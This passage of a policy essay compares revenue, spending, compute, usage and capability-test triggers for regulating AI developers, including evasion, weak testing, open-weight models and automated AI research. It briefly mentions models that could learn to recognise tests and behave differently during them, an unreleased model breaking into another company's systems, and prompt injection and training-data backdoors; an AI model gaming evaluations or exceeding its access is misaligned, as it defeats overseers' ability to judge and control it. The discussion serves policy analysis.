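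The banks were avoiding a small cost. *Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) uses the clustering to estimate it at 0.41 per cent of annual profits at $10 billion in assets and another 0.11 per cent at $50 billion. That comes to about $4 million a year for a $50 billion bank and, by the same arithmetic, under $700,000 for a $10 billion bank. Banks' own survey estimates were usually much higher. Legislators should therefore be cautious about AI companies' estimates of what a new duty would cost them.

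Financial-technology companies can grow without the fee cap applying to their debit cards, as long as they offer the cards through partner banks that each stay below $10 billion. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), which criticises the threshold, says the exemption has helped such partnerships to flourish.

### What an AI developer could do

SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer and its affiliates together, so a developer can't get below the revenue threshold by moving sales to an affiliate. But it doesn't combine the revenue of companies that neither control each other nor share a controller. Suppose a laboratory trains a frontier model and licenses it for $100 million a year to an independent company, which sells access for $900 million. Neither owes the full duties, because the laboratory has too little revenue to be a large frontier developer and the seller hasn't trained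 a frontier model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan list four legal doctrines that could help:

- Veil piercing lets a court ignore the legal separation between a company and its owners when they abuse it.
- Substantive consolidation lets a bankruptcy court pool the assets and debts of related companies.
- The integrated enterprise test in labour law treats nominally separate firms as one employer if they share management, ownership and operations.
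- Common-control tests in banking group companies that answer to the same controller.

They expect evasion to be easy to spot, because only a few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier. That is probably true of a sham subsidiary, but it is less clear that any of the four doctrines would cover the licensing deal above, in which both companies are real and independent. Courts also tend to apply such doctrines after a dispute has begun, which is late for a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe.

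A broader definition could work sooner. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) define a developer broadly enough that it can include several legal entities in a formal partnership. If a legislature also combined the partners' revenue, the rule might cover the licensing deal.

Casper and colleagues mainly examine how developers could understate costs and compute. DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model, but this left out the cost of R1, the stronger model whose outputs helped to train it. A developer could also publish a half-trained model, treat it as a free public resource, and count only the remaining work. To prevent this, they suggest counting anything the same developer released in roughly the previous six months. They also recommend itemised reports and separate thresholds for cost and compute.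 With only one threshold, a developer could stay under it by switching between machine-generated data, which is cheap but uses a lot of compute, and human-written data, which is expensive but uses none.

Firms can also move revenue between years. A developer on track for $510 million in 2027 could deliver $15 million of work in January instead of December, report $495 million and stay out of the higher tier throughout 2028.

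The most harmful ways for a developer to keep revenue down are to give its model away or to delay selling it. Giving the model away brings in no sales but lets anyone download it, and nobody can recall the copies. A developer that delays sales could still use the model internally, for instance to speed up its own research. SB 53 would then not require it to send summaries of the risks of internal use to the state, because only large developers must do so. Developers have other reasons to do both, so an open release or a late launch isn't evidence of evasion.

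### Is a $500 million line worth dodging?

For most fast-growing developers, holding revenue below a $500 million threshold to avoid the full oversight duties isn't worth it. Suppose a company has $450 million in revenue and its sales triple every year. To stay below the threshold next year, it would have to turn away more than $850 million in sales. Even if the full duties cost $10 million a year, no sensible company would give up that much revenue to avoid them.

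Banks cluster just below $10 billion because they grow slowly. At 5 per cent a year, a bank takes about four and a half years to grow from $8 billion to $10 billion, and it gives up little by pausing there. An AI developer whose sales triple every year has only about a one in five chance of ever reporting annual sales between $400 million and $500 million. Similarly, in Alvero and colleagues' model, firms well past a threshold don't shrink to get below it, because they would lose more than the rules cost them.

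Delaying a few sales until the next year costs a company little, but it helps only if the company would otherwise land just above the $500 million threshold. A company that triples its sales has about a 3 per cent chance of landing between $500 million and $515 million. The tactic would also delay oversight by only one year, since the next annual figure would be too far above the threshold. A year can still matter, because at the pace of late 2026 the length of software tasks that AI can complete grows about tenfold in that time.

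Developers with flat sales have more reason to stay below the line, and heavier duties would give any developer near it more reason to do so. If crossing the $500 million line meant delaying a release at a cost of $5 billion, complicated licensing deals to stay below it would be worth the lawyers' fees. Legislators can spread the duties across several thresholds so that each adds less, as they often do for banks. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* notes that governance and auditing requirements for banks tighten at $500 million in assets and again at $1 billion. The Cleveland Fed's results suggest that smaller steps still cause some clustering below the thresholds.

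### The reward for not looking

Capability triggers instead tempt developers not to look for dangerous abilities when finding one would create a duty. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law with such a trigger would give developers "quite perverse incentives" to avoid investigating, analysing and disclosing what their models can do. They consider this especially harmful because the public gets most of its knowledge of these dangers from the largest developers.

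Suppose a test costs $5 million and has a 20 per cent chance of revealing an ability that would force a delay costing $500 million. Testing would then cost the developer $105 million on average ($5 million plus a fifth of $500 million). If regulators catch and fine half of the developers that don't test, the fine has to exceed $210 million for testing to be cheaper, whereas California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

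This calculation leaves out the developer's own reasons to test, which may include avoiding lawsuits, reassuring customers or protecting its own systems. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that Astra might have reached the company's Critical threshold, even though the finding slowed the model's release. The disclosure is evidence against the strongest version of Ball and Ramakrishnan's prediction. But OpenAI had written the rule itself and could decide what a halt involved, so the finding probably burdened it less than it would have under a strict legal duty.

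The objection applies most strongly to scope triggers. If the law covers a developer only after it finds something dangerous, the developer has no legal duty to look. If the law covers developers based on compute or spending, it can require them to run the test.

### Narrow tests, weak elicitation and new thresholds

A developer that is required to test its models can still test them badly. It could ask written questions about biology when the danger is that the model gives practical help, or test a model's hacking ability with poor tools and little time. Suppose a model breaks into a network in 5 per cent of attempts. Five independent attempts have a 23 per cent chance of at least one success, while 50 have a 92 per cent chance. A report based on five failures could be truthful and still mislead its readers. Honest testers with tight deadlines make the same mistake, so intent is hard to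 prove.

Firms can also cheat outright. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency learned that Volkswagen had designed software to recognise an emissions test and change how the car ran until the test was over. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* warns that AI developers could do something similar, and that models could learn to do it without instruction. Tests affect what a model learns only if developers train it on those tests or on similar tasks, so the essay goes too far when it describes tests as feeding directly into learning. But a model that recognises a test could still behave differently during it.

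Developers sometimes have a commercial reason to seek high scores. They advertise high scores on paid-work tests, just as OpenAI once stood to gain from declaring AGI. If a law used those scores as a trigger, a developer would want to show a low score to the regulator and a high one to its customers, and anyone could compare the two. This gives paid-work tests some protection against deliberate underperformance, but tests of help with biological weapons lack it because no company wants to advertise a high score on them.

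Companies can change rules they write for themselves. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and OpenAI changed its rules soon after its first warning about Astra. Neither change proves that the company was trying to avoid an obligation, since Anthropic openly cited competition and OpenAI had already reported the awkward result. But both companies changed their rules when following them had become burdensome or looked likely to.

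SB 53 requires developers to publish and justify such changes to their frameworks, which makes the changes visible but doesn't prevent them. A stricter law could hold each model to the framework in force when its training began, while still letting the developer add safeguards.

### Making developers look

The most direct reply to Ball and Ramakrishnan is to require developers to test their models regardless of what they expect to find. A law could also treat an untested model as if it had crossed the threshold. In the example above, a developer that skipped testing would then be certain to face the $500 million delay, while testing would cost it $105 million on average. The developer would want to test even without a fine, though it would still have a reason to run weak tests.

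Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a milder duty. At regular intervals, a covered developer would have to disclose whether it had discovered major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models, and what tests it had used to look for them. A developer that hadn't looked would have to say so. The duty would also cover models that were still in training or unreleased.

Outside evaluators can address weak testing better than fines can, because they can repeat the tests with more time and better tools. Their independence depends on who chooses and pays them. Illinois will require large developers to hire their own auditors, who may want to be hired again. A government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute doesn't depend on developers for fees, but it needs their cooperation to test unreleased models. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* recommends several evaluators with different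 incentives, and letting each test expire unless someone confirms that it still measures what it should.

Employees are often the only people who know that a manager cut a test short or dropped an alarming result. California's protection against retaliation therefore matters more for capability triggers than for revenue triggers, because auditors can check revenue without insiders. The protection doesn't help if nobody in the company realises that the testing was poor, and employees who own shares may hesitate to report problems.

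Penalties for under-testing need a standard that a court can apply. A law could require developers to record how many attempts they made, what tools the model had and how much computing power they used. It could then penalise false records or effort below a set minimum. An expert body would have to keep raising the minimum as attackers' methods improved.

Spending and compute triggers can also discourage testing if the tests count towards the total. Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, but they would make developers justify each exemption, because a company might label ordinary research as safety work.

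### Which measure is easier to distort?

| Measure | A cheap distortion | Cost to the company | How an outsider could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Move sales into January | Low near the line, very high far above it | Compare contracts with audited accounts |
| Research spending | Label research as something else | Low | Check itemised reports against staff records |
| Training compute | Leave out a teacher model | Low | Check data-centre records or cloud bills |
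| AI layoffs | Give another reason for the cuts | Almost none | Very difficult, since only the employer knows the reason |
| Paid-work score | Test with poor tools | Low, unless it also advertises the score | Repeat the test |
| Dangerous-capability test | Make few attempts | Negative, because weak testing saves money | Repeat the test with more effort, given access |

Capability tests are easier to distort than revenue. A developer can make a model look much weaker by spending less on testing it, but hiding half of its sales would require fraud or a costly change to its business. Distorted revenue is also easier to detect, because customers, banks and tax authorities hold records that can be checked against the developer's. Being harder to distort doesn't make revenue a better guide to danger, however, since a company can report its sales accurately and still have a model that could help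 someone build a weapon.

Outsiders can expose weak testing once a model is public, and a developer that expects this has a reason to test properly before release. A model kept inside the company carries no such risk of exposure, so a law that relies on capability tests needs to give outside evaluators access before release.

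## Developers and dangers that each measure misses

A developer can fall outside a trigger without trying to avoid it, because it has no customers, belongs to a government, or builds a kind of model that lawmakers didn't have in mind. A system can also show no dangerous abilities in any test and still do great harm because so many people rely on it. Real examples of both show gaps in each measure that would remain even if every rule applied to every developer in the world.

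Several of these examples depend on training compute, because revenue matters under SB 53 only once a developer has started training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A standard estimate is

compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where D is the number of tokens in the training data and N is the number of parameters (the numbers a model learns) that the model uses for each token. A token is a short piece of text or, in some biology models, a single letter of DNA. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, which keeps N small. The developers of these four models have published the figures needed for the estimate.

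| Model | Developer | N | D | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 (2025) | Arc Institute, an American non-profit | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| LongCat-Flash (2025) | Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company | 27 billion | 20 trillion | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| Apertus (2025) | Swiss public universities | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5 (2026) | Zhipu AI, a Chinese AI laboratory | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |

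All four fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the largest is about a fifteenth of California's.

### A laboratory with nothing to sell

Former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. By 14 November 2026 the company had released no model, product or paper, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026). It has about 50 staff and has raised about $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia in July, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reports a valuation of $32 billion and no revenue. NVIDIA (2026) announced that the deal would let SSI increase its compute by an order of magnitude, which SSI expects to do within 12 months.

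A revenue threshold doesn't cover a company with no sales, such as SSI. Nvidia's sales would count only if Nvidia controlled SSI, and $5 billion invested on top of a $32 billion valuation buys only about 14 per cent of the company. The draft federal bill would leave SSI out completely, because it applies only to companies with at least $50 million in revenue. SB 53 would cover SSI once SSI began a training run above 10^26 FLOP, but a developer in the lighter tier owes its main report only when it releases a model. Until then, SSI would mostly have to report critical safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns.

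The $1 billion spending threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest would probably cover SSI. Nvidia's money alone would come to about $1.7 billion a year if SSI spent it evenly over three years. Capability tests could show whether SSI had built anything dangerous, but no outsider can run them, and SB 53 doesn't require a company without revenue to run them itself.

This gap may not matter yet. FutureSearch estimates a 42 per cent chance that SSI will show the public nothing before the end of 2028, and expects it to reach the frontier only around April 2031. These are one forecaster's guesses about a company that publishes almost nothing. A regulator that wanted better evidence would have to get it from SSI, which is a good reason for oversight to cover such companies based on their spending.

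Thinking Machines, another well-funded young laboratory, is easier to assess. In July it released Inkling, a freely licensed model with 975 billion parameters (Tunguz, 2026), so anyone with enough hardware can test it. The laboratory has also agreed with NVIDIA to deploy at least one gigawatt of computing systems, largely for training frontier models.

### Models given away

A developer that publishes a model's weights may earn little from the model, however capable it is. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Counterpoint Research (2026) reports that K3 scored just behind the two best closed models on a widely used index. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 can do many of the tasks that brought Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion.

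Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones vary with the tests:

- Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026 on its general index.
- Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, put the gap at perhaps three to five months after K3's announcement.
- *How far behind are open models?* finds four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions.

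The larger gap on secret tests suggests that some developers train for the public ones. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a model four months behind the best models can complete tasks a little under half as long, and one nine months behind can complete tasks under a fifth as long. Either model could still be capable enough to do serious damage.

Firefox's developers sometimes publish a security fix before the updated browser reaches users. In an experiment in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each, so a criminal could have used them before users received the update.

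None of the financial measures would have singled out Zhipu, GLM's developer. Its listing prospectus shows revenue of about $27 million and research spending of about $220 million for the first half of 2025. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a year as Zhipu and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, combined. California's compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP would probably have missed Zhipu too. GLM 5.3 would fall below it even if its training took ten times as much compute as GLM-5's.

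Capability tests do better here, since outsiders found the ability by trying the model. But they found it after publication, and testing an open-weight model can prevent harm only if it happens before release.

The EU's AI Act can cover such a developer. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that a general-purpose model can come under the Act's stricter rules, whatever its training compute, if evaluations show "high impact capabilities" or the European Commission decides to include it. Caputo suspects that this works only while regulators have a few known companies to watch. If many more reach the frontier by cheaper methods, the EU's AI Office will have to choose which to examine, and will probably go back to using compute to decide.

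### Models that never leave the company

A model that only its developer uses has no customers and does not appear in layoff statistics. A revenue threshold may still cover the developer because of its other products. When an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, OpenAI was already far above $500 million in sales. If the model had come from a laboratory without products, that laboratory would not have had to send California summaries of the risks of internal use.

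Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer that uses a powerful model privately to trade on financial markets. The danger would depend partly on the staff, trading strategies and other software around the model, so a test of the model alone could miss it. The profits might eventually push the company over a revenue threshold, but SB 53 doesn't say whether trading gains count as gross revenue.

Governments can act on capability before a model has any public users. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI limited its first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, to allow time for capability assessments. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber abilities. Neither request depended on a revenue or compute threshold. But both companies intended to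 offer these models to customers, so officials knew the models existed. A model meant only for internal use has no launch date to prompt such a request, so a law would need to require regular disclosure instead.

### State projects

EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the Apertus model openly in September 2025. It has no meaningful sales, and its training compute is about two-thirds of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and far below California's threshold, so neither a sales measure nor a compute measure would cover it. That is probably the right result, since Apertus was not among the most capable models at the time and anyone can inspect it.

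A secret military project is much harder to cover. It sells nothing, its budget may be classified, and it may never release a model. Legislators have also deliberately excluded such projects. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

A capability test would work as well on a government's model as on a company's, but only the government could run it or allow someone else to. The most visible sign of a state project from abroad would probably be its computing, because large data centres need a lot of chips and electricity. No choice of measure solves this problem, so oversight has to come from the state's own legislature and courts, or from an agreement with other states.

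### A biology model and a delivery company

The Arc Institute trained Evo 2 on DNA from more than 128,000 genomes, and the model generates DNA sequences rather than text. SB 53 would not cover Evo 2, however much compute its training used, because the act applies only to general-purpose models. Revenue thresholds would also miss the Arc Institute, because it is a non-profit with little to sell.

Executive Order 14110 addressed this case by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. Evo 2 used more than 20 times the lower amount. The lower threshold would also have covered many harmless research models, which is acceptable if developers only have to file a report.

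A standard capability test would be little use, since a model that can't hold a conversation can't help a novice in the way that company thresholds describe. Testers would have to check whether the sequences it produces work. In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design viruses that infect bacteria, and some of them worked. Evo 2's developers sensibly left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, but the weights are public and others can train the model further.

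Meituan presents the opposite problem, because a revenue test alone would put it in the top tier as soon as it trained a model. Its revenue was about $46 billion in 2024, nearly all from deliveries and other local services. SB 53's compute requirement keeps it out. Alibaba, best known for online shopping, is a less clear case. Its revenue was about $137 billion in the year to March 2025, and in July 2026 it previewed Qwen 3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. Alibaba's shopping revenue doesn't measure how dangerous that model is, but the company has developed AI for years, and any reasonable scope trigger should cover it.

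Including a large retailer by mistake does little harm. A company with $46 billion in revenue can easily pay for a test, and if the test finds nothing dangerous, the retailer needs to do little more.

### Ordinary models that many services depend on

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Flights stopped and hospitals postponed treatment. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike's software did this damage because it ran on so many important machines, though it had no ability that an AI safety framework would test for.

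An AI model could fail in the same way if thousands of services relied on it. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe several ways an attacker could cause such a failure. One is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden on a web page trick an AI agent into revealing its user's information. Another is to plant material in the training data that makes the model misbehave only after a particular event occurs.

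SB 53 would probably not count this kind of accidental failure as a catastrophe. The losses could exceed the law's $1 billion minimum, but the model would not have helped with a weapon, committed a crime or escaped anyone's control.

Usage is the natural measure for this danger, and the EU's AI Act already uses a form of it. When the Commission decides whether a model poses systemic risk, it presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Revenue is a rougher guide, because a free model can have an enormous number of users. But a user count doesn't measure how badly each user would suffer, and fifty hospitals that can't work without a model matter more than 10,000 shops that use it to write advertisements.

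When many people use one model, they can also all make the same mistake. Suppose a million people ask the same question, and any adviser has a 1 per cent chance of getting it wrong. If they ask separate human advisers whose errors are independent, about 10,000 people will get a wrong answer, and the number will almost never exceed 10,500. If they all use one model that gives everyone the same answer, the average is still 10,000, but there is a 99 per cent chance that nobody is misled and a 1 per cent chance that all million are.

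Using several models helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong on one set of test questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Most shared errors will cause inconvenience at most. Programming is more serious, because if a model writes the same security flaw into thousands of programs, an attacker can use one method against all of them.

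### Cheap models and familiar attacks

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, though the methods were not new. The centre said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

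Capability thresholds are badly suited to this danger because they concern what one model can do against a difficult target. The number of successful attacks also depends on how often people try:

successful attacks = attempts × success rate

If an expert group makes 500 attempts to break into networks with a frontier model and 20 per cent succeed, it breaks into 100 networks. If criminals make 200,000 attempts with a cheap model and 0.1 per cent succeed, they break into 200. The cheap model could therefore do more damage in total even if it failed every test of advanced hacking.

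A developer's finances wouldn't reveal attackers' use of its model if it gives away the weights, since it may earn nothing from that use. Better measures are the number of incidents and the price of an attack. When the price of a working attack falls from $50,000 to $1,000, many more people can afford one, even if the best available model hasn't improved.

A trigger based on either measure should mainly impose duties on those who can still act. For example, once incidents passed a set number, a government could shorten the deadline for hospitals and power companies to install security updates. More testing of the newest models would do little to stop attackers who already have copies of old ones. Most of these attacks fall short of a catastrophe, though they would come closer if they hit many essential services at once.

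### Dangers without a test and teams of agents

Developers test for different sets of dangers. OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks most closely in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model with an exceptional ability to change people's beliefs could therefore cross a threshold at Google DeepMind but none at OpenAI.

Neither list can include a danger that nobody has thought of. Caputo notes that models occasionally show abilities that their training objectives gave no reason to expect. High spending or a large number of users can bring a developer under general duties before anyone has named the danger. This gives economic measures an advantage in scope, but it only helps if the duties include an open-ended search for problems, because the usual biology and hacking tests alone would miss the same dangers.

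Some abilities appear only when many agents work together. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a team of agents led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90 per cent on its internal research tests. Teams can also meet deadlines that a single agent would miss. Suppose an attacker has two weeks to search 1,000 pieces of software for a flaw before an update arrives, and each piece takes an hour. One agent would need about six weeks, while 200 agents would need five hours. A test of one agent would not show this difference, because each agent is equally skilled in both cases.

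Models can also make up for each other's gaps. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass its own test even though the two together pose a serious risk.

Testers can evaluate a team of agents if they know how someone will assemble it, so the problem is partly one of elicitation. Testing is much harder when the agents belong to different companies, because no single developer can test the combination. Spending on running models would show that somebody was operating thousands of agents, but it wouldn't distinguish a criminal group from a large customer service department.

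### Gradual loss of human influence

In Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment*, economic change is itself part of how the harm happens. The argument relies on four premises:

1. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need their work and money.
2. Competition pushes each organisation to replace people wherever AI is cheaper or better, even if most people dislike the combined result.
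3. As organisations need people less, strikes, consumer choices and votes lose force, and a loss of influence in one area makes it harder to resist in others. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to shape the laws that might have protected those workers.
4. Eventually people may be unable to reverse the process.

Each step could be a lawful sale of a useful product. None requires a model that can build a weapon or deceive its developer, and every model involved could stay below every capability threshold.

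Oil-dependent countries are the usual evidence for the first premise. A government that gets its income from oil has less need to tax its citizens, and some political scientists think this makes it less accountable to them. Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found such a link across 113 countries. Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed individual countries over long periods and found no such effect. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government stops depending economically on the public. Norway is weaker evidence about AI, because its government still needs Norwegian police officers, soldiers and civil servants.

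One objection is that people can keep their influence without working. Pensioners vote in large numbers and governments seek their support, and shareholders control companies they have never worked for. The reply is that voting and ownership rights depend on courts and officials to enforce them. These rights might not last if AI did most of that enforcement and few people had any economic power to defend them.

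The public can lose influence even if AI is well behaved, because a company's AI can faithfully serve the company while this happens. It would help if everyone had a capable assistant to protect their interests, but people with little money would probably have weaker assistants than the organisations they deal with.

The fourth premise is the least certain. Voters who still have power could tax AI, reserve some jobs for people or break up companies, and they would have years to notice. Kulveit and colleagues can explain why such action might become harder, but nobody knows when it would become impossible, which makes it difficult to choose a threshold.

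Ordinary economic figures could also miss the change. Suppose a government raises half its income from taxes on wages. AI then reduces total wages by 40 per cent, and new taxes on AI companies replace the lost revenue. The budget is the same size, but the share that depends on people's work has fallen from 50 to 30 per cent. A trigger for this danger should track that share, not total output or revenue. Kulveit and colleagues suggest other measures, including AI's share of the economy, counted separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes.

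This is the best case for an economic trigger meant to guard against a catastrophe, because capability tests of individual models can't replace it. It suits duties that governments carry out over time, such as changing how they raise taxes or keeping people in important posts, but it gives a regulator little reason to delay a particular model.

The table compares these cases. "Yes" means that the measure would pass a suitable threshold, whether or not any law now uses it.

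| Case | Revenue | Research spending | Use or dependence | Dangerous-capability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | No | Probably | No | Only if SSI tests |
| GLM 5.3 | No | Probably not | Yes, once copies spread | Yes |
| Internal model at OpenAI | Yes, from other products | Yes | No | Yes, if before internal use |
| Secret state project | No | No | No | Only if the state tests |
| Evo 2 | No | No | No | Only with a specialised test |
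| Meituan's model | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Only if it is dangerous |
| Ordinary model behind many services | Usually | Usually | Yes | No |
| Familiar attacks with cheap models | No | No | Yes, from incident counts | Rarely |
| Danger without a test | Only by chance | Only by chance | Only by chance | No |
| Many agents together | Only by chance | Only by chance | Yes, from running costs | Only if tested together |
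| Gradual loss of influence | No | No | Yes, from reliance on people | No |

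## Automated AI research, where the two kinds of measure meet

When an AI company uses its models to do its researchers' work, it is replacing paid labour. The ability to do that work is also a capability threshold in the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The amount of work AI has taken over is a poor guide to danger in most occupations, but AI research is an exception because the researchers develop the next model.

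Speeding up research doesn't directly harm anyone, but it may make every other dangerous ability arrive sooner. At the pace of late 2026, a rule with a 12-month lag already needs a threshold at about a tenth of the dangerous level. If automated research doubled that pace, the threshold would have to be about a hundredth of that level, and almost any model would exceed it.

In the extreme case, an AI system could design and build its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this recursive self-improvement and says that it hasn't happened and isn't inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. AI researchers are a tiny part of the workforce, and their employers can keep hiring while AI takes over their tasks. Labour statistics would therefore give little warning, and the evidence has to come from inside a few companies.

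### How three companies define the threshold

All three frameworks have one test for replacing researchers and another for faster progress.

| Framework | Replacing researchers | Faster progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | The company observes or expects "double the rate of progress", plausibly owing in large part to automated research |
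| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: like giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". Critical: a superhuman research agent | Critical: a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Use of AI has led to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

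Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's replacement tests include a price, as an employer's decision would. Suppose a company pays its research staff $1 billion a year. AI that did all their work for $4 billion a year would meet Anthropic's test but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's looser limit is better for safety, because a company racing its rivals might pay four times as much for research that it can run day and night.

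The tests of progress differ even more. Anthropic defines a doubling as two years of ordinary progress in one year. The new pace must be double the pace the company would expect without much AI help, and also double the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. OpenAI requires a fivefold speed-up, and Google DeepMind gives no figure.

Only Anthropic's test of progress can be met by a forecast. OpenAI and Google DeepMind require the faster progress to have happened already, and OpenAI calls its test a lagging indicator in its framework. By the time several months of faster progress are on record, the company has built the models that caused it.

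### Four measures of the same change

Companies report four quantities as signs that AI is taking over research: the share of their code that AI writes, the share of research tasks it completes, the money they spend on AI per researcher, and the speed-up of overall progress. Only the last is what the progress tests are about, and it can be far smaller than the others suggest. Part of the reason is a formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law:

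S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI takes over, measured by the time it used to take; s is how many times faster that part becomes; and S is the overall speed-up. If AI did its part ten times faster, automating half of the work would give a speed-up of 1.8, and automating 80 per cent would give 3.6. Even if AI did its part instantly, the speed-up could not exceed 2 with half of the work automated, or 5 with 80 per cent, because people would still have to do the rest at the old speed.

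The share of code that AI writes can be much larger than p, the share of research time that went to tasks AI now speeds up. Suppose researchers used to spend 30 per cent of their time writing code, and AI now writes 90 per cent of that code ten times faster. Then p is 0.27, and research as a whole speeds up by a factor of only about 1.3.

The volume of code is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Thomas Kwa argues in a note for the evaluator METR, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (July 2026), that coding agents alone have probably more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done. He adds that others at METR disagree.

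The eightfold rise in code output gives his view some support, because it could not have happened if other work were a strict bottleneck. If half of a project's time went on work other than coding, and every piece of code needed its share of that work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. But the extra code may also be worth less. A reader of Kwa's note replied that faster coding lets people test more product ideas, while they find good ones about as often as before.

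### What the formula leaves out

Amdahl's law treats research as a fixed list of tasks. In practice, researchers do more of whatever becomes easier, and they spend time checking AI's work. The formula also leaves out experiments, which need computing power as well as labour, and it doesn't account for ideas becoming harder to find.

Cotra tries to account for these factors by working backwards from a doubling of overall progress. In Anthropic's policy, an example of ordinary progress is a company that uses three times as much training compute and makes its algorithms three times as efficient in a year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. If compute still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one.

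Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and the computing power for experiments matter equally, so algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. To make algorithms improve three times as fast, the company needs nine times as much effective labour. The table combines her assumption with Amdahl's law and the growth rates in Anthropic's example, and again assumes that AI does its part ten times faster.

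| Share of research work automated | Speed-up of researchers' work | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Speed-up of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

On these assumptions, a company that had automated 80 per cent of its research work would improve its models only 1.4 times as fast. It would need to automate almost all of that work to reach Anthropic's threshold, or 89 per cent of it if AI did its part instantly. The exact figures depend on a very simple model, but AI will probably write most of a company's code long before it doubles the company's rate of progress.

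A company that improves faster also uses up the easy discoveries faster, so it needs still more labour to keep up that pace. Allowing for this, Cotra guesses that doubling the pace of improvement at Anthropic would now require researchers to work about ten times faster. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's first trial with experienced programmers, the participants thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them slower.

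The formula also describes a single moment, but a better model can take over more of the work and do it faster, which helps produce an even better model. METR's *Notes* describe work by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on whether this feedback could sustain itself. Because of the feedback, a threshold set at a doubling might leave little time before the next one, which is a reason to attach duties to an earlier point as well. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter duties.

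### OpenAI's tasks, spending and prediction error

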